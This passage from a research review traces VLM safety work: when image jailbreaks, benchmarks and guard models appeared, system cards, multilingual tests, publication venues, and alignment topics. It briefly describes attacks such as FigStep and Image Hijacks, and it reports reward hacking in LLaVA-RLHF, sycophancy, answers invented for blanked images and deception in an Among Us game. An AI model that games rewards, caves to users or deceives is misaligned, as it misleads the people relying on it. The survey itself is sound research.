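| Training data or guard model | Anthropic's harmlessness data, 12 April 2022 | −232 | Llama Guard, 7 December 2023 | 372 |

The early dates suggest that safety work was far more advanced for text than for images. Anthropic had published comparisons of more and less harmful answers more than seven months before ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI had offered developers a moderation tool since August 2022. Nothing comparable existed for conversations about images when LLaVA came out.

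Using the late dates reverses the result. These dates count only an automated attack on chatbots trained to refuse, a benchmark of requests that such chatbots should refuse, and an openly available guard model for conversations. The attack and the benchmark each took 239 days to appear for text, but 66 and 206 days respectively for images. The late dates are also fairer to compare because the image events are of the same kind, whereas RealToxicityPrompts tests for offensive language, not for help with a harmful request.

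LLaVA and ChatGPT are also not equivalent starting points. LLaVA was one of the first VLMs that anyone could download and question, while ChatGPT came late in a line of language models. RealToxicityPrompts appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, but about three months after OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

It is therefore hard to argue that researchers were slower to examine images than text. Image researchers had a head start because they could take their attack methods and much of their test material from older work. In 2023 they lacked the training data and filters that already existed for text, and images did worst in the third interval.

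### Should a developer's own tests count?

If developers' own safety work counts, several of the lags vanish. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V on harmful requests with images before it released the model in ChatGPT, so the first safety-training data came before the release, whereas in the public record it came 131 days after. Anthropic's report on Claude 3, released with the model, also included tests of harmful requests with images. By this measure, OpenAI handled images better than text, because it had released ChatGPT without a system card. The first system card for a model used in ChatGPT, GPT-4's, came 104 days later.

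There are good reasons to count such tests. Only the developer can examine a model before release or delay the release because of what it finds, as OpenAI did over faces. Outsiders also depended on the company for access. Until July 2023, an independent group that wanted to study GPT-4's image input had to be among the early testers or have one of the few Bing accounts that offered it.

However, OpenAI did not release the requests or images behind its percentages, so nobody else could repeat the tests or run them on another model. OpenAI also chose what to test. It studied faces and stereotypes, which went well beyond what jailbreak researchers were studying at the time, but it left out optimised images and treated weapons risks as settled. FigStep took six weeks to expose a weakness in a defence that had met OpenAI's internal target. A developer's report is good evidence that someone looked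 for problems before release, but much weaker evidence that few problems remained.

The lag is harder to judge for Bing. In the system card, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's safety teams for their partnership, so Microsoft may well have tested image input before July. But the public had no results for those 69 days, and the system card describes the version of GPT-4V that OpenAI launched in September, along with earlier versions that behaved worse on some of the same requests. It is unclear how closely the model in Bing resembled any of these versions.

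### Voice, sound and video

OpenAI repeated much of this sequence with speech. It announced GPT-4o in May 2024, gave the first paying users the new voice mode on 30 July, and published the *GPT-4o System Card* nine days later, on 8 August. Most users did not get voice mode until late September. The report focuses on speech-to-speech conversation and gives less attention to text and images. OpenAI again adapted its existing tests, this time by using a speech generator to read out written requests. This method shows whether refusals carry over to speech, but generated speech lacks much of what real recordings contain, such as background noise and people talking over one another.

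Outside researchers published jailbreaks of ChatGPT's voice mode on 29 May, 62 days before anyone outside OpenAI's testing received the new voice mode. The negative number in the table is misleading here because the attack reached the language model as text. ChatGPT's voice mode in May used separate models to transcribe the user's speech and read out the answer, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) describes. Tests with harmful spoken questions on models that process sound directly had appeared by October 2024.

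Safety evaluation of combined sound and images took longer. Omni-SafetyBench, a benchmark for models that take both audio and video, appeared in August 2025, about 20 months after Google presented Gemini as a model for text, images, audio and video. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models can judge danger when the evidence is spread over a still image, a sound clip and a spoken remark given as text. Its 1,196 scenarios come in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in only one or two details. The model has to say which is which, so guessing would score 50%.

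The two best models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen-Omni2.5-3B, both averaged about 64.5%. They had opposite faults, which are easier to see in the separate percentages of safe and unsafe scenarios that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Social harm: safe | Social harm: unsafe | Property damage: safe | Property damage: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.6 | 44.0 | 59.3 | 84.6 |
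| Qwen-Omni2.5-3B | 82.6 | 22.6 | 86.6 | 66.6 |
| OmniVinci | 34.0 | 75.3 | 16.6 | 92.6 |

Qwen-Omni missed more than three quarters of the scenarios with social harm, such as exploiting someone or excluding them because of their identity. OmniVinci labeled most scenarios dangerous, including five out of six harmless ones in the property category. Luong and colleagues found that models often based their judgment on one worrying detail and didn't use evidence from the other inputs that explained it.

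They then replaced the images with written descriptions, and accuracy improved considerably for the models they tested this way. These models could apparently reason about many of the dangers but did not recognize them in the images. Replacing the sound with a description helped the larger Qwen-Omni and Gemini but hurt two other models.

MCBench has limits as a measure of safety. The models it tests only have to classify situations, not refuse requests or help anyone. Its images and sounds are artificial, and the researchers had to leave out scenes that the image generator would not produce, including some about child safety, where mistakes would be among the most serious. It also contains no video. The commercial models in its main results date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers had released successors by the time of publication.

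### Languages other than English

On the day it released GPT-4V in ChatGPT, OpenAI said the model transcribed English text well but did poorly with some other languages, especially those that do not use the Roman alphabet. It advised people against using the model for those languages.

XSafety, a text safety benchmark in ten languages, appeared in October 2023, ten months after ChatGPT. MSTS, a suite for image input, covered 11 languages in January 2025, 16 months after GPT-4V reached ChatGPT and 21 months after LLaVA. MLLMGuard, a smaller benchmark in English and Chinese, had come out in the meantime. MSTS did not include Japanese until Noe and colleagues added it in 2026.

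People rated five models' answers to the same kind of prompt in English and Japanese. An answer was unsafe if it allowed or encouraged something harmful, and acceptable if it was safe and useful. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Unsafe: English | Unsafe: Japanese | Acceptable: English | Acceptable: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0 | 6.2 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 96.1 | 85.7 |
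| Qwen3-VL | 3.8 | 10.0 | 96.2 | 47.5 |
| InternVL3 | 11.2 | 23.8 | 71.2 | 28.8 |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 18.5 | 7.5 | 46.2 | 5.0 |

The share of acceptable answers was lower in Japanese than in English by about 10 points or less for the two commercial models, and by more than 40 points for the three open models. Most of the answers that were no longer acceptable were useless but still safe. LLM-JP-4-VL, developed in Japan, gave fewer unsafe answers in Japanese, but only because it often replied with a word or two. Noe and colleagues treat the comparison as preliminary because one of the researchers rated all the English answers, while several independent people rated the Japanese ones. With 80 answers per model, a difference of a few points could also be due to chance.

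Noe and colleagues also replaced the images in 37 prompts with ones showing the Japanese version of the same thing. The share of acceptable answers fell from 40.0% to 5.4% for InternVL3 and from 54.3% to 32.4% for Qwen3-VL, although the models recognised the new images about as well as the old ones. A translated benchmark that keeps its original pictures could therefore overstate how well a model serves people in another country.

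The largest of these benchmarks, *Lingua-SafetyBench*, has the opposite strengths. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) assembled 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages and discarded 45,000 others for poor quality. They divided the pairs by whether the harm was mainly in the image or the text, then tested 14 models. The models gave harmful answers more often in languages with less training data when the harm was mainly in the text, but more often in the languages with the most training data when it was mainly in the image.

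A likely reason for the second result is that two thirds of the image-based items contain writing in the picture, which the researchers rendered again in each language. A model that reads Arabic or Finnish poorly in images may not understand the request, and so may be safe only by accident. Shi and colleagues also compared successive and larger models in the Qwen series. Safety improved overall, but more for the well-resourced languages, so the gap between languages grew for harmful text. The set omits Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, and even its less-resourced languages have a substantial written presence online.

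### Image input in recent system cards

By 2026, image input had become a small part of what developers report. The GPT-4V system card was entirely about images, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers vision in a table and two short paragraphs. OpenAI sent the model disallowed requests that combined text and images, and measured how often a classifier rated its responses as safe. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

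A shorter section is partly to be expected, since nearly every large model now accepts images and image input no longer needs its own report. The age of the tests is more concerning. OpenAI took them from its 2025 release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser. It had replaced its older tests for general conversations with harder ones because recent models passed nearly all of the older ones. Recent models seem to do about as well on the image tests. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party collection of scores, lists results for four OpenAI models up to GPT-5 in six categories, and none is below 93.5%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, already scored between 94.6% and 99.5%. Such tests can reveal that a new model is much worse than earlier ones, but scores this high leave little room to measure improvement.

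Google has tended to report how much safety results changed between models instead of the results themselves. In 2025 it disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 9.6% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash in automated safety tests with images, compared with 4.1% worse in tests with text alone. Readers could tell that safety had declined more with images, but not how often either model gave a harmful answer. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) from Google DeepMind describes a model that accepts text, audio, images, video and whole code repositories. Each of these inputs can carry a harmful request, alone or combined with others, and public benchmarks still cover only a few of the combinations.

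## Who did the research, and where was it published?

Most of the early research on VLM safety came from university groups, mainly in China and the United States, and appeared at general conferences on machine learning and computer vision. Researchers whose main field is alignment wrote only a few of the papers. The evidence comes largely from lists that survey writers compiled for their own purposes, and each list has gaps.

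### Venues

In computer science, a paper usually circulates as a preprint before a conference reviews and publishes it. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of threats to multimodal models lists the venues of 30 representative studies. Of these, 23 deal with attacks, and the other seven introduce a model or concern hallucination, in which a model confidently describes things that are not there.

Ye and colleagues maintain a longer public list alongside their 2025 survey. It includes 85 papers first released in 2023 or 2024, of which 37 are about attacks, 32 about defences and 16 about evaluation. The table counts the papers in both selections by type of venue.

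| Venue | Li and colleagues, all studies | Li and colleagues, attacks | Ye and colleagues, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR) | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| Vision conferences (CVPR, ICCV, ECCV) | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| Language conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, COLM) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Security conferences | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other conferences and journals | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Workshops | 0 | 0 | 4 |
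| Preprint only | 6 | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 85 |

Machine learning conferences published the most papers in both selections, followed by vision conferences. Leaving out preprints, these two groups account for 15 of the 21 attack studies chosen by Li and colleagues and 36 of the 57 papers listed by Ye and colleagues. The number of preprints in Ye and colleagues' list is probably too high, because some entries are out of date. For example, their list includes ImgTrojan, an attack from the University of Hong Kong, as a preprint, but Li and colleagues record its publication at NAACL in 2025.

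The smaller differences depend heavily on who selected the studies. Li and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate their classification of threats, which gives prominence to attacks on the match between images and text. Both of their security papers fall into that category. Five of their seven attack studies from vision conferences concern poisoned training data or backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. In the longer list, only two of the six attack papers from vision conferences concern backdoors, and the other four concern jailbreaks. Although the table of 30 studies is good evidence that vision conferences published much of this work, it is a poor guide to which attacks they published most often.

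### What the conferences published

Papers at machine learning and vision conferences usually propose a method and compare its results with earlier methods. This format suits research on attacks and defences, which can be compared by how often attacks succeed. These conferences published 15 of the 37 attack papers and 13 of the 32 defence papers listed by Ye and colleagues. HADES, which hides harmful keywords in pictures, and ECSO, which has a model answer from a description instead of the image, both appeared at ECCV in 2024. VLGuard, the safety-training dataset, appeared at ICML the same year.

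Of the 12 evaluation papers that had left the preprint stage, eight went to machine learning or vision conferences, perhaps partly because NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. Only three went to language conferences, even though new datasets are a common contribution there. Language conferences stand out more for publishing only one attack paper, compared with five on defences and three on evaluation, although these numbers are too small to show a firm preference.

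Security conferences expect a paper to state its threat model, meaning who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. The two security papers in the shorter table both describe attacks that disrupt how a model relates images to text, and neither attack is meant to get past a refusal. One paper came from the group at Cornell Tech that had earlier hidden instructions in pictures and sounds. Prompt injection and altered inputs suit a security paper because they have a clear victim, which a jailbreak often lacks. This may be one reason jailbreak papers were published elsewhere.

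Security researchers did work on jailbreaks, but counting papers by venue understates their contribution. The FigStep team, for example, included Xiaoyun Wang, a cryptographer known for breaking the hash function MD5, and one of its institutions was the National Financial Cryptography Research Center in China. The team published at AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence.

Conference dates are also a poor guide to when a paper became influential. Of the nine attack papers from 2023 in the longer list, only one, by Zhao and colleagues on making VLMs misdescribe pictures, reached the main programme of a conference that year. FigStep came out as a preprint in November 2023 and appeared at AAAI more than 15 months later, after other groups had used it to test their defences.

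### Institutions and countries

The next table sorts the same 85 papers by the country of the first institution that Ye and colleagues list for each.

| First institution | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China, including Hong Kong | 5 | 39 |
| United States | 6 | 20 |
| Germany and the United Kingdom | 1 | 7 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 |
| Elsewhere, or not given | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 72 |

In 2023, groups in the United States and China led about the same number of papers, but in 2024 groups in China led more than half. Part of this difference could come from the survey's selection of papers, since four of the six people who wrote it work at Wuhan University and may know Chinese research better. But the 2024 gap is too large for a few missing American papers to explain.

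Counting only each paper's first institution hides a lot of collaboration. Institutions in Singapore are listed first on four papers in the table but contributed to 14. The National University of Singapore and Tsinghua University in Beijing appear on the most papers, with nine each. Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory follow with eight each, then Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the University of Oxford with seven each.

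A single researcher can account for much of an institution's total. Jindong Gu co-wrote six of Oxford's seven papers, including MM-SafetyBench and the tests of GPT-4V by Chen and colleagues. Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singaporean internet company, contributed to the May 2023 attack paper by Zhao and colleagues and to three more attack papers in 2024, all four with Tianyu Pang as an author.

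Among companies, Tencent appears on four papers, and Meta wrote the one on its Llama Guard classifier for images. None of the 85 entries lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an institution. These companies tested their own models and published the results in system cards, which the list does not cover. The list also omits at least one important paper, the June 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind.

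The share of papers about defences rose as the number of papers grew. Nine of the 13 papers from 2023 are about attacks, and two are about defences. In 2024, there were 30 papers on defences, 28 on attacks and 14 on evaluation. The earliest paper on the list is from late May 2023, so the list grew by just under two papers a month over the rest of that year and by six a month in 2024.

Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) give a much larger estimate in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey of attacks on VLMs. They report that a Google Scholar search found about 2,670 papers on the subject from 2024, 37 times as many as Ye and colleagues list for that year. They chart totals for 2022 and 2023 but state a number only for 2024, and they do not give their search terms beside it.

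The two figures measure different things. Google Scholar searches the full text of many documents, so its results can include papers that mention such attacks only in passing. They can also include theses and duplicate versions. Dai and colleagues also use "VLM" more broadly, to include CLIP and image generators. Their figure is probably far too high as a count of research on the safety of chatbots that accept images, while the list kept by Ye and colleagues is a selection and leaves papers out. Both sources are better evidence that the field grew than of how large it is.

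### Workshops, surveys and a competition

Workshops at large conferences publish early work faster than the main programmes. Qi and colleagues presented their work on a single image that weakens refusals at the second Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning, held with ICML in July 2023, about five weeks after they released the paper. That autumn, Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen presented an attack that makes VLMs produce text chosen by the attacker, at a workshop on adversarial robustness held with the vision conference ICCV. A team from Tsinghua and the company RealAI presented its attack on Google's Bard at a NeurIPS workshop.

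The first two workshops already existed for researchers who studied adversarial examples. When these researchers took up VLMs as a new target, they could publish their work without founding a venue or joining the alignment community.

Surveys followed in 2024, and Ye and colleagues compare seven from that year. Three deal only with jailbreaks, one focuses on image inputs, and another covers adversarial attacks on vision tasks more generally. Ye and colleagues present their own survey as the first of these to cover attacks, defences and evaluation together. Dai and colleagues compare their work with four earlier surveys, and Li and colleagues with seven, including the one by Ye and colleagues. By early 2025, the literature on VLM safety was large enough for survey writers to argue about how to organise it.

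Researchers did not settle on common categories for attacks on vision-language models. Ye and colleagues sort attacks by whether they happen during training or use. Dai and colleagues sort them by aim, and distinguish jailbreaks from what they call camouflage attacks, which make a model give false information, and exploitation attacks, which make it more expensive to run. Li and colleagues sort them by where the problem arises in the model's handling of images and text. The same paper may therefore appear alongside quite different work under each scheme, and Li and colleagues discuss the attack by Qi and colleagues in two of their own categories.

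*Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of 129 papers on red teaming for generative models, criticises earlier language model surveys for often overlooking multimodal attacks or covering them only briefly. Researchers who relied on those surveys could easily have missed how much vision and machine learning conferences were publishing on the subject.

By 2025, the field also had a competition, the ATLAS challenge, in which 86 teams attacked multimodal models with combinations of images and text, first in a white-box setting and then in a black-box one. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, reports on it. As often happens in a small field, several organisers had already worked on VLM safety by producing attacks, writing benchmarks or surveying the results. Dacheng Tao co-wrote the survey by Ye and colleagues and the benchmark SafeBench, Philip Torr co-wrote several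 Oxford papers on attacks, and Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, had worked on MSSBench.

Some recent projects cover both text and images from the start. In October 2025, MLCommons (2025), an industry and academic consortium that develops benchmarks, published a working paper on measuring resistance to jailbreaks in language models and VLMs. The ICML programme for July 2026 lists a talk on jailbreaking image editors through visual prompts directly after a study of how jailbreaks bypass refusals inside a model. These examples show contact between the two areas, although a shared conference session does not mean that the researchers cite or work with each other.

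### The part played by alignment researchers

The clearest early link to alignment research is *Image Hijacks*, from September 2023, which showed that one image could control a VLM's answers. Its four authors came from Harvard, Cambridge and the University of California, Berkeley. One was Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to study how to make AI systems beneficial to people. Another, Scott Emmons, also worked on alignment at Berkeley.

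Emmons and Luke Bailey, first author on *Image Hijacks*, later worked with Schaeffer and colleagues on a study of why image jailbreaks rarely transfer between VLMs. The team also included Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, both of Anthropic, and a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. *Image Hijacks* appeared at ICML in 2024 and the transfer study at ICLR in 2025, so alignment researchers were publishing at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers.

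The paper that introduced the text attack GCG also had a co-author from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

Annual reviews of technical AI safety offer a rough check on how much attention alignment researchers paid to images. The first, the 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, groups current work by research agenda. Among its agendas for understanding and controlling models, the closest to VLM safety belongs to Leap, a start-up that wanted to explain what vision models had learned. The section on red teaming lists several researchers and papers from 2023 but not *Image Hijacks*. The review's writers say they did not seek out the considerable amount of work by academics who don't describe it as alignment, which partly explains the omission.

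They tried to correct this the following year in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) by searching conferences and preprints for work that had not appeared on the main alignment forums. Even so, the review's sections on red teaming and unusual model behaviour include only one paper specifically about attacking VLMs, by Schaeffer and colleagues. It appears in both sections, under different versions of its title.

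Neither Ye and colleagues' 72 entries for 2024 nor Li and colleagues' table includes that paper. Both also omit the study by Rando and colleagues, from Meta and ETH Zurich, of jailbreak images for models that convert pictures into tokens. *Image Hijacks* appears in both, so the survey writers did not ignore alignment researchers altogether. But the 2024 review includes one paper on image jailbreaks, and the longer VLM list, which has dozens of papers, does not include it.

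It is harder to compare how many people worked in each field. The 2024 review estimates that between 10 and 50 people worked full-time on its red-teaming agenda. The 72 papers from that year in the VLM list have several hundred authors in total, but many probably spent only part of their time on safety. The red-teaming estimate also covers only part of alignment research. The review separately estimates more than 100 people each for evaluation and interpretability.

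The third review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers about 800 links and has no agenda devoted to images. Its writers say they processed every arXiv paper on alignment and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. A search centred on alignment can miss VLM safety papers that use other terms. The review deliberately leaves out misuse, the problem that most jailbreak research addresses, and focuses on preventing future AI systems from causing large unintended harm.

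Some work on images may be listed under broader headings. On its website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* divides 183 papers on evaluations into 12 types. Deception, scheming, self-replication and hiding abilities during a test each have their own type, but images do not. The largest type, with 57 papers, covers general red-teaming work, where a paper on image attacks would most naturally belong. *Shallow Review* also notes that academic AI safety research in China is growing, but it does so in a section on AI companies and does not cover VLM research separately.

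## Which alignment questions did multimodal research take up, and which did it leave aside?

Besides studying whether a model refuses harmful requests, alignment researchers ask whether it deceives people, whether it learns to score well in training without doing what its makers wanted (reward hacking), how people could supervise a model more capable than they are, and what happens inside a model when it answers (interpretability). In 2023, VLM safety researchers mostly studied jailbreaks. Others borrowed RLHF from text models that year, but they used it to reduce hallucination in descriptions of pictures. Most VLM work on the other alignment questions dates from 2024 to 2026.

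### Human feedback against hallucination

Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced LLaVA-RLHF in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (September 2023) and described it as the first VLM trained with RLHF. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 human judgements on pairs of answers about images. Annotators had to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. The instructions mentioned harm once, as a limit on how helpful the model should be.

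As usual in RLHF, a second model, the reward model, learned to predict these judgements and guided LLaVA's training. In early attempts it sometimes missed hallucinations, because Sun and colleagues had built it from a VLM with the same weakness. To fix this, they gave the reward model extra facts, such as five captions of the picture. They also penalised long answers, which tended to contain more hallucinations, and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

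The table shows the results for the smaller LLaVA. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers relative to those of text-only GPT-4. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions that made the larger LLaVA hallucinate, and GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers without hallucinations.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| Better instruction data | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Better data and ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
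| Better data and RLHF with extra facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF produced answers that GPT-4 rated much higher, but it did not reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues think the model had learned to get higher rewards by writing more, which makes this an early report of reward hacking in a VLM. More than half of the total gain on MMHal-Bench came from better instruction data, before any human feedback. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can also score well on that benchmark.

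Multimodal researchers treated reward hacking as an obstacle to making models more accurate, while text-only researchers have come to study it in its own right. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewarded.

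In December 2023, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used human feedback in a more detailed form. Their annotators rewrote the false parts of about 1,400 answers, with 2.65 corrections per answer on average. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the corrected version, using a form of DPO that gives the corrected words more weight:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

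Here $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens in answer $y$, $c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is 5, so a corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones, and dividing by it keeps longer answers from gaining an advantage.

People then checked the model's answers to 146 questions. The share with at least one hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, while GPT-4V's share was 45.9%. The paper's headline figure of 34.8% is the relative drop for invented or misidentified objects alone, from 33.6% to 21.9%. About half of the overall improvement came without the corrections, because training on an ordinary set of human-written answers about pictures had already lowered the rate to 65.1%.

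Neither team reported whether its model became better at refusing harmful requests. Sun and colleagues used a method from alignment research to fix what they saw as a fault in image-text matching. Researchers began using preferences between answers to improve refusals in 2024, with datasets such as SPA-VL.

### Agreeing with the user against the picture

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. Researchers often attribute it to RLHF, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. It is easy to test in a VLM with a picture, a clear question and a user who insists on the wrong answer.

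In 2024, two teams each described their work as the first of its kind on VLMs. *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (2024), which appeared in February, introduced MAD-Bench, a set of 1,000 prompts that conflict with their pictures. The paper calls these prompts deceptive, but here the user deceives the model, not the other way round. In August, *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added misleading hints to questions from five existing benchmarks. For example, the user asked whether there was a dog in a picture that contained one, then added that there didn't seem to be. All five open models tested became less accurate.

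Zhao and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The model processes both the leading question $x_l$ and a neutral rewording $x_n$, and then chooses each token $y$ with probability

$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid x_n, v) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid x_l, v)\right)$$

where $v$ is the image and $\ell$ is the model's raw score for the token. If the hint raises the score of a token, the subtraction lowers its probability. A larger $\alpha$ makes this correction stronger.

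*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, October 2024) introduced MM-SY, which has 150 questions on each of ten simple visual tasks, such as counting objects or naming a colour. After the model answered correctly, the user asked it to switch to a wrong answer. GPT-4V switched in about 31% of cases when the user made a suggestion or objected politely, and in 57% when the user flatly rejected its answer. LLaVA-1.5 switched in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the user's tone.

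Li and colleagues tried three ways to make LLaVA-1.5 less sycophantic. They also measured how often the model accepted a true correction after a wrong answer. The table gives the sycophancy and correction rates in per cent.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Gives up a correct answer | Accepts a true correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Prompt telling it to be confident | 87 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 25 | 42 |
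| DPO | 5 | 2 |

A helpful model should accept true corrections far more often than false ones. Only fine-tuning produced a sizeable gap between the two rates, at 17 points. The DPO version accepted almost no corrections of either kind, although its training included examples in which the user was right. It would still rank as the best of the four if they were judged only on how rarely they accepted false corrections.

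Both teams classed sycophancy as a form or cause of hallucination, so VLM research first treated it mainly as an accuracy problem. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) moved closer to alignment researchers' concerns by asking whether pressure also changes the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They gave five recent models 462 questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, and kept only the questions each model first answered correctly.

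When the user pushed a wrong answer in the same message as the question, Gemini 3 Flash adopted it in 17.0% of cases and Mistral Small 4 in 59.6%. Simply stating the wrong answer was the most effective form of pressure, succeeding in 57.9% of cases on average, more than appeals to authority or to what other people think. Some models resisted better when the pressure came in a second message, after they had already answered, but others did not. Grok 4.2's rate of adopting the wrong answer fell from 36.9% to 10.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 40.1% to 51.2%.

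Islam and colleagues then replaced the reasoning a model had written under pressure with its earlier reasoning, and let it answer again. On the mathematical questions, this reversed 79.2% of the sycophantic answers, so the changed reasoning seems to have caused many of the wrong answers. Three of the five models also served as judges, but Islam and colleagues found no sign that the judges favoured their own model families.

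### Unfaithful reasoning and deception

Written reasoning helps people supervise a model only if it mentions what actually determined the answer. In what they call the first comprehensive study of this problem in VLMs, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two marked objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They added a cue that favoured one of the answers. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option, and others were in the image, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. They measured a cue's influence as a difference in accuracy:

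$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{cue favours the right answer}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{cue favours the wrong answer}}$$

GPT-4.1 then read the reasoning in cases where the cue had changed a model's answer. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, acknowledged relying on the cue far more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reinforcement-learning models acknowledged cues in images less often than cues in text. Some reasoning led towards the right answer and then switched abruptly to the wrong one, which might serve as a warning when the model doesn't mention the cue. The main test had only 100 questions. OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so a cue missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full text.

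A model can fail to mention a cue it used without deceiving anyone, since it may have no internal record of having used it. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked for cases in which a model has relevant information and answers as if it did not. They gave nine open VLMs questions with the images blanked out. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, their measurements indicated that the model had registered the blank image, yet it made up an answer. Four out of five of these answers gave no hint that the image was blank. The rate of such made-up answers rose from 25.5% in the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72B version, but it was close to zero in the newer Qwen3-VL.

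These answers mislead the user, but the model may have learned to always answer because every question in its training data has an answer. *MoHoBench* tests a related form of honesty, using questions that cannot be answered from the picture.

The purpose of a false statement is clearer in games with hidden roles. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two of the eight players are impostors who secretly kill the others. The other six complete tasks and try to vote the impostors out. Twelve models played 1,152 matches. Gemini 3 Flash won 70.8% of its matches as an impostor, and the two weakest models won 36.5%.

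The three most successful impostors pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. Text-only versions of such games cannot capture this kind of physical deception. But faking tasks may not have caused the wins, since in a separate set of 192 games with two models, impostors who did it more often were no more likely to win. Models that won often as impostors also tended to win as ordinary players, with a correlation of 0.71, so the game partly measures general skill. Because the game assigns the impostor's role, it tests whether a model can deceive, not whether it would do so unprompted.

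The models also needed help to play. When impostors had only a first-person view, they made no kills in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave all players a text description of where everyone was along with the images. Working with text, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) could test deceptive tendencies in a range of realistic situations in *DeceptionBench* without first having to solve navigation problems.

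### Oversight and interpretability

The supervision of more capable models seems to have received the least attention in VLM research. One method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2018 and first tried it on pictures of handwritten digits. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two expert VLMs that disagree about an image argue over the answer, and a less expert language model tries to use their arguments to find the truth. The arguments can also serve as training data for reasoning about images. Because the debates cover only questions the experts disagree on, they cannot correct a mistake that both experts make.

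Interpretability developed in the opposite direction, from images to text. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published detailed studies of an image classifier in 2020, and Goh and colleagues studied CLIP's neurons in 2021. Olah, who worked on both projects, later led similar research on language models at Anthropic. When VLMs appeared, researchers could have used methods from both image and language interpretability to study the models' safety.

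Li and colleagues linked LLaVA-1.5's sycophancy to weak attention to the image in the model's later layers, and reduced the sycophancy by strengthening that attention. But according to Park and colleagues, studies that edit a model's internal states to change its behaviour rarely examine how text and images interact.

Park and colleagues' experiments show that such measurements can mislead. A classifier using LlavaGuard's ordinary internal representation distinguished harmless, openly toxic and implicitly toxic inputs with 91.3% accuracy. When they tested it on whole groups of examples held out of its training, accuracy fell to 33.4%, about chance for three equally common classes. A classifier that used only the information added by combining text and image scored about 98% in both tests.

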